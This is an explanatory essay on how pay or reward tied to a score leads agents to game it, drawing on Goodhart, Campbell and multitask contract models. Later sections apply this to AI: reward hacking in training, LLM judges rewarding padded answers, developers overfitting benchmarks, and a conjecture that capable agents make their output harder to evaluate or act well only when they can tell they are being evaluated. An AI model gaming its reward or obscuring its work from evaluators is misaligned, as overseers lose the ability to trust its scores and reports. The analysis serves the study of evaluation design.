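# Gaming of evaluation scores: when agents paid for a score lower the quality it was meant to measure

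## Scores, quality and two claims about gaming

A score is a measured number on which an agent's pay, reward or ranking depends. The agent may be a person, a firm or an AI system. Quality is what the evaluator wants and hopes the score will measure, and gaming means acting to raise a score by means other than better work. Social scientists have written about gaming since at least the 1950s, and they now mostly discuss it as Goodhart's law and Campbell's law. Machine-learning researchers later took up the subject because they train and rank their models by scores. Much of the argument is about what gaming does to the work itself, since it sometimes makes the work worse and sometimes only makes the score a less accurate measure of quality.

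A school district might pay an English teacher a bonus for her pupils' marks on a vocabulary test. The marks are the score, and the quality is how many words the pupils know. According to figures from the testing researcher Daniel Koretz in Education Week (2008), a typical high school student knows about 11,000 root words, and the test has room for perhaps 40. Those 40 words matter mainly as a sample of a larger domain, as Koretz (2011) explains in *Measuring Up*. If the sample is fair, a pupil who knows 30 of the 40 words probably knows about three quarters of the domain. The teacher can raise the marks by teaching vocabulary, or she can get hold of the 40 words and drill them. If she drills them, every pupil scores full marks but learns at most 40 words, less than half of one per cent of 11,000.

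The district would rather pay for vocabulary directly, but testing every pupil on every word would take weeks. It also can't easily observe the teacher's effort or ability, which she knows and it doesn't. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The principal (the district) pays the agent (the teacher), who can hide information about effort and qualifications, as The National's *An economist explains the work of this year’s winners* (2016) puts it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) lists further reasons why a true goal may be unusable as a score: it may take too long to compute, it may be hard to describe, or nobody may know exactly what it is. The paper's example is "being a good scientist", which institutions replace with scientific impact, and then replace impact with citation counts.

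Braganza (2019), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, adds that some parts of a goal show only in the long run, and that the parts easiest to count are the likeliest to enter the score. What gaming damages will then tend to be whatever is hard to count, and evidence of the damage will be hard to collect for the same reason. An evaluator can of course stop paying for scores and offer a fixed salary. The background material to the Nobel Prize (2016) in economics treats the choice between fixed and performance-based pay for teachers as a standard question of contract theory, with no answer that fits every case. (One cost of performance pay is that it draws effort towards whatever the score counts.)

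### Goodhart's and Campbell's statements

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, made his remark at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. In a bibliography of its publications, the Reserve Bank of Australia (1990) traces the first reference to "Goodhart's Law" to his conference paper on British monetary management. Central banks at the time wanted to control inflation, and they used the money supply as an intermediate target. There are several ways of totalling the money in an economy, and each bank picked the total that had moved most steadily with national income. The relationships then broke down, most severely for the totals that the banks had picked. Goodhart commented that a regularity in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

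*Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account apparently written by Goodhart and reposted by a central-banking blog, describes the line as a humorous, throwaway remark based on limited observation. He seems not to have meant it as a theory. The account gives two reasons why the idea holds so widely. People subject to a target change their behaviour to meet it, and the authority that set the target also wants to report success, so it may ignore manipulation it notices.

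Most people know Goodhart's law in the later wording of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A newsletter post, *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, objects that this can't be right, since Goodhart himself advised on New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, which began modern inflation targeting. The objection counts against Strathern's wording, but less against Goodhart's 1975 remark, which describes a tendency. Central banks also cared about inflation itself, whereas the money supply was only a proxy for it, so targeting inflation leaves less room for the score to diverge from the quality it is meant to measure.

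The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar view from studying social programmes. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), an earlier version of which he presented in Hungary in May 1974, he proposed two "pessimistic laws" about quantitative indicators used in social decisions. The first is that the more people use an indicator, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". The second is that heavier use also makes the indicator more likely "to distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to track.

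Campbell's police example shows the difference between the two claims. Some American police departments were under pressure to show a high clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes that they solved. An officer could raise the rate by not recording a complaint, or by waiting to record it until someone had solved the crime. Either makes the rate inaccurate but may leave policing unchanged. Plea bargaining, however, raised the rate and also made justice worse. Campbell reports a 1966 finding by Skolnick that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more of the department's old unsolved burglaries, and Skolnick believed that in many cases the burglar hadn't committed them.

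Campbell's school example comes from Texarkana, where private contractors taught children who had fallen behind and were paid according to each pupil's gains on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to specific items on the final test. When an outside evaluator found out, the contractors replied that the agreed goal was, by definition, a higher score on that test. Campbell thought achievement tests could be valuable indicators under normal teaching, but that they lost this value and distorted the teaching once higher scores became its goal. He gives no figures for how much the Texarkana children learned, so the case is good evidence that the scores became a less reliable indicator but weaker evidence that the teaching got worse.

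His Soviet example better shows harm to the activity itself. A nail factory made the largest nails when planners judged it by the weight of its output, and the smallest when they judged it by the number of items. Either way, the economy had more nails of one size than anyone needed and too few of the others.

Campbell's evidence is, as he said, "predominantly anecdotal", but he offers one comparison with something like a control. In Chicago, people distrusted the voting figures and widely trusted the census, even though the vote count had elaborate precautions and the census had few. He thought this was because votes had always decided jobs, money and power, while politicians had until recently made little use of census figures. The comparison fits the claim about the indicator but is not evidence for or against the other claim.

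### The weak and strong forms

Campbell's two claims correspond to two forms of Goodhart's law. In the weak form, the score tracks quality less well once pay depends on it. In the strong form, quality itself falls once pay depends heavily enough on the score. In his own sentence, Goodhart asserts only the weak form, that a statistical relationship breaks down. He does not claim that inflation got worse as a result.

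The weak form can be true when the strong form is false. If one teacher drills the 40 words and her colleague doesn't, the marks no longer show which class has the larger vocabulary, though neither class's vocabulary has shrunk. If both teachers drill the words, every pupil gets full marks and the test can't rank anybody.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a similar distinction mathematically. They write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is an error, which in their main results is independent of the goal. They then select the candidates with the highest M, more and more strictly, and check whether M and G are still correlated among those who remain. In one case, G is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution. Selecting on M raises the average G at first, but past a certain strictness the average G stays flat while M keeps rising. They call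 this a weak Goodhart effect. In the strong effect, very large errors are common enough relative to the spread of G that the correlation at the top can turn negative, so stricter selection lowers G.

Their weak form is somewhat stricter than the one defined above. It requires that further pressure on the score has become useless, whereas the one above requires only that the score track quality less well, and such a score can still be worth something. In their model the effect arises without anyone cheating, because picking winners by a noisy score is enough to produce it.

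### Four outcomes

Changes in an agent's behaviour differ in which way they move the score and which way they move quality, compared with the work the agent would otherwise have done. Four combinations matter for gaming.

| Score | Quality | Outcome | In the vocabulary class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Improvement | The pupils read more, learn more words and get better marks. |
| Rises | Stays the same | Falsification | The teacher corrects wrong answers before she hands in the papers. |
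| Rises | Falls | Degradation | The teacher gives up weeks of reading to drill the 40 words. |
| Falls | Falls | Distortion that does not pay | The teacher gives up the reading to drill a leaked list, and the list is a fake. |

In a fifth case, quality rises and the score falls. For example, a teacher might replace useful test practice with better lessons. The teacher would be working honestly but would earn less under the pay scheme.

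The same act can belong in different rows. Spending class time on the 40 words is close to pure falsification if it takes an afternoon that would have been wasted anyway, but it is degradation if it takes a term and displaces other lessons. Telling the two apart requires knowing what the agent stopped doing, which the score doesn't record.

Falsification may also do harm later. ASCD's *Teaching to the Test*, an article from an American educators' association, notes that valid results help teachers to see which pupils need more vocabulary work, and help districts to decide where to put their resources. Once a teacher has drilled the test's own items, the results are no longer a sound basis for those decisions. The lessons that produced the false marks may have been no worse than before, but next year's lessons suffer because the evaluator was misled. Showing this later harm requires different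 evidence from showing that the original lessons got worse.

Braganza sorts practices in a similar way, by whether they help or hurt the score and the goal, and he quantifies the worst case, in which an agent works only for the score. He treats the score and the goal as two directions with an angle between them. The cosine of that angle is the effect on the goal of one unit of effort towards the score. At 0 degrees the score is perfect. At 60 degrees a unit of effort brings half a unit of quality, at 90 degrees it brings none, and beyond 90 degrees it lowers quality. Braganza presumes, without measuring it, that most real scores lie below 90 degrees, which would make even work done only for the score mildly useful. He expects the angle to move towards 90 degrees as systems grow more complex.

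### What counts as pay for an AI system

When a language model is trained by reinforcement learning, a number called the reward plays the part of pay. The model produces outputs, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that outputs with higher reward become more likely. If a trick earns more reward than good work does, training makes the trick more common, whether or not the model wants the reward or has anything resembling an intention to cheat. The same can happen in human institutions. In Braganza's simulation, agents with low scores drop out and offspring of the high scorers replace them, so practices that raise scores can spread without anyone choosing them for that reason.

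The company that builds the model is an agent in the more familiar sense. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and a high rank can bring customers, investment and prestige. So there are two layers of incentives, reward for the model and rank for its developer, and both are meant to reflect how well the model serves its users.

Many of these scores now come from an LLM judge. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a large amount of text to write text and follow written instructions. To use one as a judge, someone gives it a task, one or more answers and grading instructions, and asks it to score an answer or pick the better one. Developers use LLM judges where no answer key exists, as with summaries or advice, and where human graders would be slow and expensive. The score may serve as a reward in training or as a benchmark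 result.

Suppose a judge favours long summaries, and a model pads its summaries with repetition. If readers skip the padding, the model gains marks by falsification. If the padding buries the main point, the summaries have degraded. If the judge actually dislikes padding, the model loses marks as well as readers.

### A warning and a reassurance

The claim that "gaming lowers quality" is therefore ambiguous. Campbell meant it as a warning that people will distort the work because doing so raises their pay, and the work will get worse. The claim can also be reassuring, because if distortion damages the work and the damage lowers the score, the agent loses money by distorting, and an agent who cares only about pay won't do it. Distortion lowers quality on both readings, but it raises the score on the first and lowers it on the second. Evidence that quality fell can't decide between them without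 evidence of which way the score moved. Neither reading covers falsification, which leaves quality unchanged.

The reassurance holds only if the score falls whenever quality falls, for every distortion available to the agent. This is a demanding condition, and a vocabulary test with 40 known words is far from meeting it. Some scores that measure how much one agent's report reveals about another's come closer, because an agent that only rewrites its report can destroy such information but can't add to it.

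Real cases are an imperfect guide because agents learn to abandon distortions that aren't rewarded. A teacher who loses her bonus over a fake word list won't use one again, and reinforcement learning moves a model away from outputs that get low reward. The distortions that last long enough for someone like Campbell to record them are therefore mostly the ones that are rewarded. A collection of such cases can show that degradation happens, but not how many other distortions the scores had already discouraged.

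## How pay for a score moves effort away from quality

How much gaming harms quality depends on what the agent gives up to do it. Economists study that trade-off with multitask models, in which an agent divides effort among several activities and the principal pays for a score that reflects some of them better than others. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which presents the best-known of these models, begins with an American dispute about paying teachers by their pupils' test results. Supporters thought the pay would make teachers work harder, while opponents thought teachers would give up encouraging curiosity or improving pupils' writing to teach the basic skills on the test. Both effects can occur at once, and what happens to quality depends on which is larger.

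### When gaming only wastes effort

Suppose the vocabulary teacher can put effort into teaching or into drilling a leaked word list. The vector a lists the amount of effort she puts into each, f lists how much quality a unit of each kind of effort produces, and g lists how many score points it produces. Quality is f·a and the score is g·a, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Effort costs her ½|a|², which is half the sum of the squared amounts, so each further unit of an activity costs more than the one before. The district pays her b per point.

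She chooses a to maximize b(g·a) − ½|a|². One more unit of an activity raises her pay by b times its entry in g and raises ½|a|² by the amount she is already doing. She stops when the two increases are equal, so a = bg and quality is b(f·g).

If a unit of teaching yields one unit of quality and one point, while a unit of drilling yields three points and no quality, then f = (1, 0), g = (1, 3) and f·g = 1. At b = 1 she puts one unit into teaching and three into drilling. Quality is 1, the score is 10, and drilling accounts for 4.5 of her total effort cost of 5, or 90 per cent. That share is the same at any level of pay. Doubling the pay still doubles quality, because she does twice as much teaching as well as twice as much drilling.

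In this model, more pay lowers quality only if f·g is negative. This requires an activity that raises the score and directly damages quality, by enough to outweigh any quality the pay adds through other activities. Gaming that has no direct effect on quality can't make f·g negative. If each unit of drilling undid a unit of learning, f would be (1, −1) and f·g would be −2, so every increase of 1 in b would lower quality by 2 units.

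The angle between f and g is Braganza's angle between goal and score, and f·g is negative when this angle exceeds 90 degrees. The economist George Baker argued in 1992 that an agent paid on an imperfect proxy misallocates effort, and that the best contract therefore ties pay to the proxy less strongly than standard theory suggests. In *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002), he describes a performance measure by two parameters, distortion and risk. Distortion is the angle between f and g, and risk is the random noise in the score.

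The angle θ also affects how much the district should pay. Quality minus the cost of effort is b(f·g) − ½b²|g|², which is largest at b = (f·g)/|g|². The district and the teacher then share cos²θ times the surplus they would have if the district could pay for quality directly. In the example, θ is about 72 degrees, so the best b is only 0.1 and they get a tenth of that surplus. At b = 1, the teacher bears an effort cost of 5 to produce one unit of quality, so the district and the teacher together would be better off with no bonus. Noise lowers the best b further if the teacher dislikes risk, because the district has to compensate her for an uncertain income.

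Weak pay is therefore the right response to a badly aligned score even in this fairly benign model, although it forgoes 90 per cent of the surplus. Quality drops below its unpaid level only if f·g is negative. This is partly because a teacher without a bonus does nothing in the model, so the unpaid level is zero. The model also assumes that drilling doesn't leave her with less energy for teaching.

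### When gaming takes time from work

Holmstrom and Milgrom drop both assumptions. In their main applications, a worker enjoys work up to a limit, and the burden of effort depends only on the total, so attention given to one activity makes attention to every other activity more burdensome.

Suppose an agent has 10 hours. An hour of work yields 1 unit of quality, 1 score point and private satisfaction worth 4 to the agent. An hour of gaming yields 3 points but no quality or satisfaction. If the agent is paid b per point, an hour of work is worth b + 4 to the agent and an hour of gaming is worth 3b. Once b exceeds 2, gaming is worth more, so the agent switches all 10 hours from work to gaming. The score rises from 10 to 30 and quality falls from 10 to 0.

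Below b = 2 the bonus doesn't change the agent's behavior, since it would have worked the full 10 hours without one. At b = 2 the evaluator pays 20 for work it could have had for free. At b = 2.5 it pays 75 for no work, but an evaluator who looks only at the score would think the bonus had tripled output.

The sudden switch comes from assuming that every hour of work is equally satisfying. Suppose instead that satisfaction starts at 8 an hour and declines steadily to zero by the tenth hour, so the total is still 40. The agent now works until the satisfaction from a further hour falls to 2b, the extra money that gaming would bring. The agent therefore works 10 − 2.5b hours.

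| Pay per point | Quality, constant satisfaction | Score | Quality, declining satisfaction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| 3 | 0 | 30 | 2.5 | 25 |
| 4 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

(In the row for b = 2, the agent with constant satisfaction is indifferent and keeps working.) With declining satisfaction, any bonus lowers quality, though a small one lowers it only a little.

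The returns per hour are the same as the vocabulary teacher's, with f = (1, 0) and g = (1, 3), so the angle between score and quality is still 72 degrees and f·g is still positive. Quality collapses anyway because the agent's hours are fixed, so the agent can only swap one activity for the other. Swapping an hour of work for an hour of gaming raises the score by 2 and lowers quality by 1. Braganza presumes that most real scores lie below 90 degrees and therefore do some good. That would apply to an agent with effort to spare, but paying a busy agent for a score well below 90 degrees can still lower quality.

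Real agents are probably somewhere between these extremes. One way to represent this is to add a term c·a₁a₂ to the teacher's cost, where a₁ is teaching and a₂ is drilling. At c = 0 the two don't interfere, and at c = 1 only their total matters. Suppose she also enjoys teaching enough to do some of each. At her best choice, the effect of a little more pay on teaching is proportional to 1 − 3c, so quality falls as pay rises whenever c is above one third. The 3 is the number of points drilling earns for each point that teaching earns, so when a score is easier to game, pay starts to lower quality at a smaller c.

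Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best bonus for a teacher when the district can measure her results in basic skills but not her work on higher-order thinking. The numerator of their formula is B₁ − B₂(C₁₂/C₂₂). B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much effort the teacher withdraws from the unmeasured task for each extra unit she puts into the measured one. The numerator is therefore the value of the extra work on basic skills minus the value of the work on higher-order thinking that it displaces. If the displaced work is worth more, the formula gives a negative bonus, which is a fine for good results. A teacher could usually avoid the fine by lowering her pupils' marks without losing anything herself, so in practice the district should pay no bonus, even when the test measures basic skills perfectly.

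Their starkest result concerns a contractor remodelling a home. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time but can't measure his courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless if he neglects those entirely. The contractor is willing to work a certain number of hours and doesn't mind how he divides them. Any bonus for finishing on time, however small, then moves all his attention to speed, so the owner does best with a fixed fee. This holds even if the contractor is indifferent to risk, so it doesn't depend on the usual economic argument for fixed pay, which is that it protects workers from risk. It does require that he have no preference between careful work and fast work. If an agent prefers careful work, a small enough bonus won't change how he divides his time, as in the 10-hour example when b is below 2.

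### What weaker pay relies on

A fixed fee or salary gets good work only from someone with another reason to do it. In the 10-hour example, that reason is satisfaction worth 4 an hour, and the highest safe bonus is half that amount. An agent who gets no satisfaction from work will game the score for any positive bonus and has no reason to prefer work to idleness without one, so no value of b reliably gets quality from that agent.

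The evaluator usually can't tell which agents are motivated. Suppose half the agents get satisfaction worth 4 from an hour of work and half get 1, and the evaluator sets b = 1. For the less motivated half, an hour of work is worth 2 and an hour of gaming is worth 3, so they game. Average quality falls from 10 to 5 while the average score rises from 10 to 20. The agents who game produce nothing, but they have the highest scores and earn three times as much as the others, so an evaluator who promoted people by score would promote them.

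Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two further ways to protect work that nobody can measure. An employer can restrict competing activities, for instance by forbidding a salaried employee to do outside business on company time. It can also give the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to another person on a salary. This second approach requires tasks that can be separated. A school could have different people teach basic skills and higher-order thinking at different hours, but the vocabulary teacher drills and teaches the same subject to the same pupils, so those tasks are hard to separate.

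Some patterns in real contracts fit the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on the electronics industry in which the difficulty of measuring an individual's sales was the best predictor of whether a firm used its own sales staff instead of independent representatives. In fast food, franchise holders kept at least 90 per cent of their sales revenue, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentives tied to sales or profit. These patterns are evidence about which contracts firms choose, but they don't show whether quality would have fallen under other contracts. The field studies of schools, hospitals and job training address that question.

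### What more scores can do

An evaluator can also keep paying for the score but measure more things. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2019) shows when this succeeds. In the paper's model, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among activities, each of which raises one or more features, meaning things the evaluator can observe. The evaluator combines the features into a score and wants the agent to divide its effort in a particular way.

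In their example, a student has a test and some homework, and marks rise in proportion to the hours spent. An hour of study adds 2 to both marks. An hour of cheating adds 3 to the test mark alone, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 to the homework mark alone, so dishonesty raises either mark faster than study does. If each piece counts for half of the grade, however, an hour of study adds 2 to the grade and an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5, so the student studies. The same is true for any weight on the test between one third and two thirds, but if the test counts for the whole grade, the student cheats.

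Some weighting of the two marks will get the student to study if matching the gains from an hour of study by other means would take more than an hour. Here it takes 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, so such a weighting exists. If cheating and copying each yielded 5 points an hour, they would take only 48 minutes in total, and the student would never study under any rule that rewards higher marks. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this test works in general, and that if any rule of that kind induces a given division of effort, a simple weighted sum does too. If no weighted sum works, a more complex formula won't help, and the evaluator needs to measure different things.

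The same condition applies to the 10-hour example, leaving satisfaction aside. Twenty minutes of gaming raise the score as much as an hour of work, so no rule based on that score alone will get any work done. Suppose the evaluator adds a second test on which an hour of work also yields 1 point. To get work done, matching an hour of work on both tests by gaming must take at least an hour. Gaming the second test must therefore take at least 40 minutes per point, so it can yield at most 1.5 points an hour. At exactly 1.5, the only weighting that works puts one third of the weight on the old test and two thirds on the new one.

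Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the evaluator knows how much each activity adds to each feature, so the chosen weights can become wrong as soon as someone finds a faster way to cheat. Setting two pieces of coursework also helps only because the student has to game them separately. If one trick, such as getting both answer keys, raised both marks by 3 per hour, no weighting would make study worthwhile.

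Kabra, Karzand and colleagues (2024) set a stricter requirement in *Score Design for Multi-Criteria Incentivization*. Any change that lowers none of the published scores must also worsen none of the performance metrics the evaluator cares about, such as a hospital's death and readmission rates. They leave effort out and ask how few scores can summarise the metrics while meeting this requirement.

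One score is generally too few. A simple average of two metrics rises by 1 when one improves by 3 and the other worsens by 1. In one example from Kabra and colleagues, death rates from pneumonia and from COVID-19 move together perfectly, so an agency can publish either as its only score. In another, a hospital can lower its pneumonia death rate only by overusing antibiotics. The agency then has to publish both the death rate and antibiotic overuse, and the guarantee holds only because no change improves the two at once. The minimum number of scores depends on how the metrics move together, and Kabra and colleagues give it exactly under mild conditions. It can also depend on whether scores may have negative weights, which means a hospital sometimes loses points for improving a metric. In one case with four metrics, three scores are enough if negative weights are allowed, and otherwise the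 agency needs four.

A single weighted average does meet a weaker standard if every weight is positive. A hospital that has reached the highest possible average can't improve any metric without worsening another. But it may have let some metrics get worse while raising its average.

Basing pay on several scores is difficult mainly because a hospital receives one sum of money. If one score rises and another falls, the guarantee doesn't determine what the payer should do. If the payer adds the scores together, hospitals can again raise one at the expense of another. The guarantee also covers only the metrics on the list.

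### What evaluations of AI systems miss

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that evaluations of AI systems always leave out some dimensions of quality. (Reward hacking is the machine-learning term for gaming a training reward.) Their main theorem rests on four axioms: output quality has at least two dimensions, the evaluation covers fewer dimensions than quality has, the agent responds to the evaluation, and the agent's resources are finite. A fifth axiom, about tools, comes in later.

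In their model, the agent acts as if it maximised a weighted sum of the quality dimensions. If the principal gives dimension i the weight wᵢ and the evaluation gives it the weight rᵢ, the agent's own weight is λrᵢ + (1−λ)wᵢ. Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the influence of the evaluation on the agent's behaviour, and 1−λ is the influence of goals the agent shares with the principal. For a dimension outside the evaluation, rᵢ is zero, so the agent's weight is only (1−λ)wᵢ. Unevaluated dimensions therefore lose the most weight relative to their true importance. Since total effort is fixed, the agent gives them less effort than the ideal division would.

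The proof is sound for interior solutions, where every dimension gets some effort, but it supports a narrower conclusion than "gaming lowers quality". It compares the agent's division of effort with the ideal one, which may be better than anything the agent would do without the evaluation. At λ = 0 the model's agent serves the principal perfectly, which could be a fair description of a devoted teacher. But a language model gets much of its useful behaviour from training on rewards, so removing the reward wouldn't produce the ideal.

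Wang and Huang's claim that reward hacking is a structural equilibrium that no alignment method can remove depends on their axioms and on the assumption that each unit of effort improves only one dimension. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom example, the teacher sees two marks but not the student's effort, yet can weight the marks so that the student spends every hour studying, because studying raises both. Wang and Huang acknowledge that effort on evaluated dimensions can also improve unevaluated ones. They say, without proof, that this weakens the distortion but doesn't remove it.

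They also propose a distortion index, the agent's weight on a dimension divided by the principal's. According to one of their corollaries, an evaluated dimension gets more than its ideal share of effort exactly when its index is above 1. Developers could compute the index before releasing a model, because they can calculate how strongly a reward model (the program that assigns the reward) responds to each feature of an output. If human raters find it hard to tell a pleasing wrong answer from an unwelcome right one, the reward will overweight pleasing the user, and the index predicts flattery.

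That corollary leaves out the shared budget. For example, three equally important dimensions might each have weight 1, with λ = ½ and evaluation rewards of 10, 2 and 0. Their indices are then 5.5, 1.5 and 0.5. If quality grows with the square root of effort, effort is proportional to the square of the index, so the second dimension gets about 7 per cent of the effort, though its ideal share is a third. The index still ranks dimensions correctly when they are equally important and equally easy to improve, but a dimension with an index above 1 can get less than its ideal share of effort.

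The fifth axiom concerns agents that use software tools. Each tool adds a dimension of quality (whether the agent uses it correctly), and so do many pairs of tools (whether the agent passes the right output from one to the other). If every pair counts, 10 tools bring 55 dimensions and 100 tools bring 5,050. An evaluation team that managed five checks per tool would cover 91 per cent of the dimensions with 10 tools, but only 10 per cent with 100. Wang and Huang prove that coverage shrinks towards zero as the number of tools grows, unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of that number. Quality may not fall with coverage, though, because many pairs of tools may hardly matter. Wang and Huang suggest giving the same model larger sets of tools and measuring its quality on dimensions outside the evaluation, but they report no such experiment.

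They also make two conjectures, which they label as unproven. One is that above some level of capability, an agent will put part of its effort into making its output harder to evaluate, because this raises its score more than further production would. The other is that just above that level, a more capable agent may leave the principal worse off. The argument for a threshold is that further production brings smaller and smaller gains, while the gains from confusing the evaluator grow. A complete proof would have to show that the gains from confusion overtake those from production only once as capability rises, and they haven't shown this in general.

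In this model, relying on intrinsic motivation corresponds to lowering λ, so that the system acts on the principal's goals even where nobody is scoring. Wang and Huang propose to estimate λ by comparing behaviour with and without evaluation. The estimate is less reliable if the system can tell the two conditions apart, because it may then behave well for the evaluation.

The companies that build models face the same problem with public benchmarks. In *Strategic Evaluation*, a 2026 paper from Stanford and Harvard, Truong, Wang and colleagues model a developer who knows which tasks a leaderboard covers and trains for those, which can happen without any leaked questions. The developer really improves at the published tasks but neglects others that users need. They prove that when an evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter, no fixed, published selection can guarantee the best outcome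 for society. For any such selection, there is some set of outside tasks on which the developer's best choice falls short.

In their more concrete version, a model has several skills but limited capacity, so the squares of its skill levels can't add up to more than 1. If eight skills are equally useful, the best model has a level of about 0.35 in each. If a benchmark covers only four of them, a developer who trains for it raises those four to 0.5 each and leaves the others at 0. The benchmark average rises by 41 per cent, but the average over all eight skills falls by 29 per cent. As in the 10-hour example, with training capacity in place of hours, quality falls only if the developer would otherwise have spread its training more evenly.

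Their remedy is to keep the test tasks secret and draw them at random. A developer who can't predict the tasks does best by training for every task it thinks might come up. These may include tasks the evaluator has never heard of, since the developer doesn't know how little the evaluator knows. The shortfall from the best outcome is then at most proportional to the gap between the tasks the developer expects and the tasks that matter to society. But if the developer correctly guesses that the evaluator tests only four skills, it will train only for those four.

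Kleinberg and Raghavan were doubtful about secrecy, because information leaks out through an evaluator's decisions and insiders gain an advantage. Truong and colleagues model this leakage. Scoring a model on more tasks per round makes the score less noisy, but it also shows the developer more tasks. Their bound on the damage grows with kt/(kt + N), where k is the number of tasks per round, t is the number of rounds, and N is the number of tasks in existence. With 400 tasks and 10 drawn per round, the bound reaches half its maximum after 40 rounds. The evaluator can offset this by continually finding gaps in its coverage and adding tasks to fill them.

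Simulations tested the scheme using the results of 48 AI systems on MMLU-Pro, a large question benchmark. The evaluator knew tasks for only four of eight skills. Under random testing, a simulated developer with broad knowledge and enough samples came close to the best outcome. Publishing the tasks kept the result lower, however many tasks the evaluator used. Over 200 rounds, misalignment kept growing when the evaluator never updated its tasks, but otherwise peaked and then declined. The simulated developers follow the model's assumptions, so the simulations check the mathematics but show little about how real companies would respond.

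Updating may also be slow in practice. Truong and colleagues report that HELM, a benchmark collection started at Stanford, added about 20 benchmarks over five years, while researchers elsewhere produced hundreds every year. Secret tests also make it harder for outsiders to check the evaluator's work.

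## Gaming that falsifies the score and leaves quality unchanged

A website's owner can raise its search ranking without making the site more useful. The owner adds popular search terms to the text and metadata, and the search engine counts them. This differs from effort diversion because the owner gives up no useful work to do it. It still makes the ranking less informative, since a high position may now reflect either the site's quality or only its owner's skill at search engine optimisation.

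Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, study agents that differ in two hidden ways. An agent's natural action is the one it would take without a reward, and its gaming ability is how easily it can take a higher one. As the rewards for high actions grow, the actions reveal more about gaming ability and less about natural actions.

In a simple linear version, the natural action is the agent's quality, and

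score = quality + b × gaming ability,

where b is the strength of the reward. The b comes from the agent's own choice. Suppose inflating the score by z points costs z²/2g, where g is gaming ability, and each point pays b. The agent stops when one more point would cost as much as it pays, which is at z = bg. If quality and gaming ability are independent and each has variance 1, the score has variance 1 + b², and the share due to quality is 1/(1 + b²).

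| Strength of reward, b | Variance of score | Share due to quality | Share due to gaming ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 5 | 20% | 80% |

Quality is the same in every row, so this is the weak form of Goodhart's law without the strong form. An agent making its best choice still spends b²g/2 on inflating its score, so doubling the reward b quadruples that spending.

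The information is lost because agents differ in gaming ability. If every agent inflates its score by 20 points, an evaluator who knows this can subtract 20 from each and lose nothing, and one who only wants a ranking needn't even subtract. (A maximum score spoils this, as in the vocabulary class where every pupil gets full marks.)

The effect of gaming also depends on whether higher-quality agents tend to be better at it. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, expect a positive correlation in college admissions, because richer families can buy both better schooling and better test preparation. For online reviews they find a negative correlation plausible, since sellers who pay for fake reviews may also cut corners on the product. With a correlation of −0.5, the covariance between score and quality is 1 − 0.5b. This is zero at b = 2 and negative above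 it, where a higher rating indicates a worse product even though gaming has not changed any product.

*Muddled Information* also finds that showing a score to more observers can make it less informative for the existing ones, because it raises the stakes. A teacher might use a quiz to find out which pupils need help. If universities start asking for the quiz marks, some pupils will get coaching for the quiz and the teacher will learn less from it.

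### Giving a gamed score less weight

An evaluator who expects gaming can give the score less weight. Suppose a college sets scholarships in proportion to a test score and wants them to match students' preparation. The weight it puts on the score is also the students' reward for raising it, so b is now that weight. With the same variances as before, and after the college corrects for average inflation, its expected squared error is (1 − b)² + b⁴. The first term is the error from responding too little to real differences in preparation, and the second is the error from rewarding differences in gaming.

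| How the college chooses the weight | Weight | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the test | 0 | 1.00 |
| Minimises the error, allowing for gaming | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Re-estimates until the weight fits the data | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Uses data from before the test mattered | 1 | 1.00 |

The weights are from an example by Frankel and Kartik, and the errors follow from their formula. A college that relies on old data does no better than one that ignores the test. If it keeps re-estimating as students respond, it can settle on a weight of 0.68, which fits the data produced under that same weight. It does slightly better with a weight of 0.59, because students then game less and their scores are more informative.

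The college will find it hard to keep the weight at 0.59. Students' behaviour at that weight produces data that would justify a weight of 0.74, so an admissions officer looking at this year's figures would want to raise it. Competition adds to the pressure, since a bank that deliberately underuses credit scores is at a disadvantage against banks that don't. Ball's *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019) considers an intermediary that combines the data into a score and gives the decision-maker only the score. This coarser information can improve the decision-maker's predictions, because it limits the temptation to respond more strongly to the data.

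All of this assumes that the evaluator has no use for gaming ability. *Stakes and Signals*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, tested the theory in Brazil, where similar students took the same standardised test either as a low-stakes check on schools or as a high-stakes entrance exam for top universities. The gap between rich and poor students was wider on the high-stakes exam, which is consistent with wealthier students having prepared for it. But scores on the high-stakes exam predicted college outcomes better than scores on the low-stakes one.

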